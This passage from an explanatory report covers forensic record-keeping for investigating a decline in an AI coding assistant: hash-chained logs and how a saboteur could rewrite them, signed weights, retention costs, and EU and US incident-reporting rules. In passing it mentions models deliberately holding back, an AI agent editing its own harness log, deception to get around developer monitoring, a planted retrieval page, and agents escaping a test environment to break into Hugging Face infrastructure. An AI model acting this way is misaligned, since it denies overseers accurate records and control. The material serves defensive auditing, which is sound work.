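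Few of these entries are conclusive alone. An old bug can stay hidden until a new kind of request triggers it, so unchanged software is only moderate evidence against a bug. The last row is the weakest evidence, because a model might hold back for a reason that nobody recognises in the prompt.

The full assembled prompt is probably the most valuable record for a company that rents its model. It shows what the harness trimmed, which pages the system retrieved, and whether a note gave the model a reason to fail. A log of only the programmer's request and the final answer leaves all of this out.

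Stored evaluation outputs should include the answers as well as the scores. Suppose the company saved 500 fixes that passed in May and runs them through June's tests. If only 444 still pass, the right answers have changed for one fix in nine, which would account for the entire drop from 90% to 80%. The team needs the saved answers to do this check, which takes an afternoon and doesn't require running the model.

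Other entries require a rerun, and the team needs more than the prompt to do one. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the result can depend on the model version, how the software prepares the input, the sampling settings, the random seed, the state of the retrieval store and tools, and the routing. A team that can't restore all of these should run each request several times and compare pass rates, because a single different answer is weak evidence.

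### How a hash chain exposes an altered log

Records are useful against a saboteur only if the saboteur can't quietly change them. A common protection is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which presents a system for controlling what AI agents may do, calculates each entry's hash this way:

hash of entry = H(hash of previous entry, entry number, contents of entry)

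H is SHA-256, a standard hash function. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same output.

Suppose someone using the account "dana" plants a page in the coding company's retrieval store and later edits the log to blame an automatic process. The two-character hashes below are made up, and real ones have 64 characters.

| Entry | Original contents | Original hash | Contents after the edit | Hash after a full rewrite |
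|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harness release 212 goes live | 4B | Unchanged | 4B |
| 2 | Account "dana" adds page 88 to the store | 9E | Account "nightly-sync" adds page 88 to the store | 17 |
| 3 | Team restores release 211 | C2 | Unchanged | 6A |

If the saboteur changes only the account name in entry 2, the entry no longer hashes to 9E, and anyone who recalculates the hash will notice. The saboteur can replace 9E with the new hash, 17, but entry 3 still lists 9E as the previous entry's hash, so the two entries no longer match. Deleting entry 2 would leave a gap in the numbering.

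A saboteur who controls the entire log can also recalculate entry 3. The chain is then consistent, and no check of the log alone will reveal the edit. The only remaining sign is that the latest hash has changed from C2 to 6A, which an investigator can detect only if somebody kept a copy of C2 where the saboteur couldn't reach it.

*aiAuthZ* suggests sending the latest hash to outside storage that doesn't permit changes, or to a public log. Who keeps the hash matters because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, a log that an organisation runs itself still requires everyone to trust that organisation. If the company sends out a hash only once a day, a saboteur can rewrite up to a day's entries before the next one is sent.

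The method is well established. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a way to record and replay the work of AI agents, traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on digital timestamps. A related kind of log now records the certificates that identify websites.

### Entries that nobody wrote

A hash chain protects the entries in a log, but it can't detect an event the logging software left out or an entry that was false from the start. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment on logs that an agent's harness kept about itself. The researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged them all.

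The result of zero follows from how a chain works, so a larger experiment would hardly change it. The result of 28 out of 28 is less certain. It is good evidence that an outside log detects most faults like the ones injected, but a saboteur who could reach both logs might escape detection.

The coding company may already have an independent record of its requests in its bills. If the harness logged 10,000 requests last week and the provider charged for 10,050, 50 are missing from the log. The bill doesn't show what those requests contained, and failed connections could explain some of the gap.

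It is therefore harder to rule out unauthorized acts than to prove one. A single authentic entry can be enough to show that an account acted without permission. To show that no account did, the company needs independent records that would have captured any such act through any route into its systems, and very few companies have them.

### Signed weights, builds and answers

A digital signature connects a file to whoever holds a secret key. The provider calculates the hash of its weights and signs the hash with the key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, recalculate the hash, and confirm that the file is the one the provider signed.

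Comparing the hash of the weights file with a recorded one might have ended the trouble with LlamaGen at ByteDance in minutes, because the noise allegedly added to the weights would have changed the hash. But this check covers only the file, so it would miss an attack on a chip's memory such as GPUHammer.

A signed build record does a similar job for software. It lists the source code and steps that produced a release, and the system that built the release signs it. NovaFabric names in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore as established projects in this area. With such records, the coding company's infrastructure team could match each harness release to exact code changes and spot a file on a server that didn't come from any approved build.

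These tools suit ordinary software, which goes through a fixed series of steps, but training a model involves more data, more machines and often several rounds. NovaFabric also describes Atlas, a system that extends the tools' approach to training by combining public logs with trusted hardware, meaning chips that can prove what software they are running. Another method lets a provider prove a model's evaluation result without revealing the model's weights.

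None of this proves which model answered a particular request. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing capability "model version attestation", meaning a verifiable, dated link between an observed answer and the model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving software that produced it. For example, the server could sign a short record with each answer, containing hashes of the request, answer, weights and settings.

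Ordinary server software could sign a false record as easily as a true one, so the signature would have to come from trusted hardware whose key the provider can't extract. Customers can't normally get records signed this way today. For example, the configuration codes that OpenAI returns are unsigned, and customers can't check what they refer to.

All these signatures, when valid, show that nobody has altered an item since it was signed, but not that the item was sound at the time. If the provider trains on poisoned data and signs the resulting weights, the signature will still verify. Similarly, a build record can be accurate and still include a harmful component that a trusted employee approved.

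Signatures can still help date a change. If the weights on the server today have the same hash as they did when the model was performing well, the team can rule out recent retraining as a cause.

### What the records cost

Storing text is cheap. Suppose each fix takes 50 calls to the model, each with a 100,000-token prompt. A token takes about four bytes to store, so at 100 fixes a day the company would store 2 gigabytes a day, or 730 gigabytes a year. Keeping a year's worth would cost less than $20 a month at common cloud prices, even without removing the text that successive calls repeat.

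The model's intermediate results take up far more space than the text. A model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, would generate 2 million bytes per token. That is 500,000 times as much as the text, so the same fixes would produce about a million gigabytes a day. It makes more sense to save the prompt, settings and weights and recompute the intermediate results when needed, though the recomputation may not reproduce a hardware fault.

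Privacy limits record-keeping more than storage space does, because the prompts most useful for explaining a failure may contain a customer's private code or personal details. Privacy rules slowed Anthropic's search for the Claude bugs in 2025. Keeping every record for years would also give an intruder far more to steal.

*aiAuthZ* offers a partial solution. It encrypts the sensitive contents of each entry and calculates the chain from hashes of those contents and from the system's decisions. The operator can later erase the encrypted contents, and the chain still verifies. After that, an investigator can still prove that a request took place and what the system decided, but can't read the request. That may be enough to show who added a page to the retrieval store, but not what the page told the model to do.

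Short retention also makes slow attacks harder to investigate. If a company deletes prompts after 30 days and notices a two-week decline two weeks after it ended, it has only two days of prompts from before the decline began. As a compromise, the company could save 2% of fixes for a year. That would leave about 60 a month, enough for a rough comparison but probably too few to catch a rare trigger. The company can also run its own test tasks every week and keep those records indefinitely, since they contain no private data.

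A saboteur who runs the logging is the hardest to defend against. An administrator can switch logging off for ten minutes or filter out one account, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun list logging practices that suppress traces as one way to frustrate an investigation. An AI agent that can write to its own harness's log poses the same problem. A gap in the log on the day the decline began is suspicious, but a bad release can break the logging along with the product. The best protection is to have different people keep the records of the harness, the retrieval store and the network on different machines, so that a saboteur has to alter all three consistently.

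### Logging duties in European law

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these records compulsory for "high-risk" systems. This category covers AI in certain regulated products and listed uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to trace how they functioned. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep any logs they control, normally for at least six months.

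These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

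Even when the logging rules apply, a company could probably comply with them and still lack much of what an investigator needs. Article 12 doesn't specifically require companies to record the full assembled prompt or hashes of the weights, and it doesn't require anyone outside the company to hold a copy of the log. The 2026 amendment lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to retain data and documents, which could keep an existing log from expiring but wouldn't help if the prompt was never recorded.

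### Whether an unexplained decline must be reported

Several laws require AI companies to report serious incidents. The details for the two American states come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 after a death, or 2 for the gravest disruptions and most widespread violations | Formally since August 2026, but see below |
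| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the article's duty to report, and the amendment didn't change that date. But the amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so the duty seems to apply to almost nothing until December 2027.

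The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) comes closest to mentioning the coding company's problem. It lists "significant drops in accuracy" among its examples of incidents and malfunctions. A drop becomes reportable, though, only if it leads directly or indirectly to one of the harms in the Act:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
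- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A ten-point fall in the accuracy of a medical system would therefore count if it led a doctor to miss a serious illness, but not if staff caught every error in time. The Commission hadn't published a final version by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, so the details may change.

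If a drop does cause such harm, the provider can't wait to report it until it knows why the model got worse. Article 73 requires a report once it is reasonably likely that the system caused the harm. The provider may send an incomplete report first and investigate afterwards. An organisation that uses the system must tell the provider immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours.

California's law depends more on the cause. Tampering with a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, it happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that quietly wrote worse code would rarely qualify. New York's law also covers critical safety incidents, but an ordinary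 decline in coding quality seems unlikely to count as one there either.

The coding company therefore almost certainly has nothing to report. Its assistant isn't used for any of the high-risk purposes, nobody has been hurt, and the company doesn't develop frontier models. Its provider might have to report the decline if the cause is grave enough, but nobody knows the cause yet. A developer that attributes a decline to bugs and stops investigating may never learn that it had something to report, so a law of this kind gives it little reason to look further.

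Even a far more dramatic event has raised doubts about what the law covers. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI told the public and European regulators. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the same incident to argue for better rules on sharing information.

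Where Article 73 does apply, the provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The Commission's draft gives software updates, configuration changes and modified log files as examples to consider. Rolling back a release to see whether performance recovers could easily fall under this rule, and it is one of the most useful tests an investigator has. A provider that has kept complete records can run the same test on a copy and leave the original unchanged.
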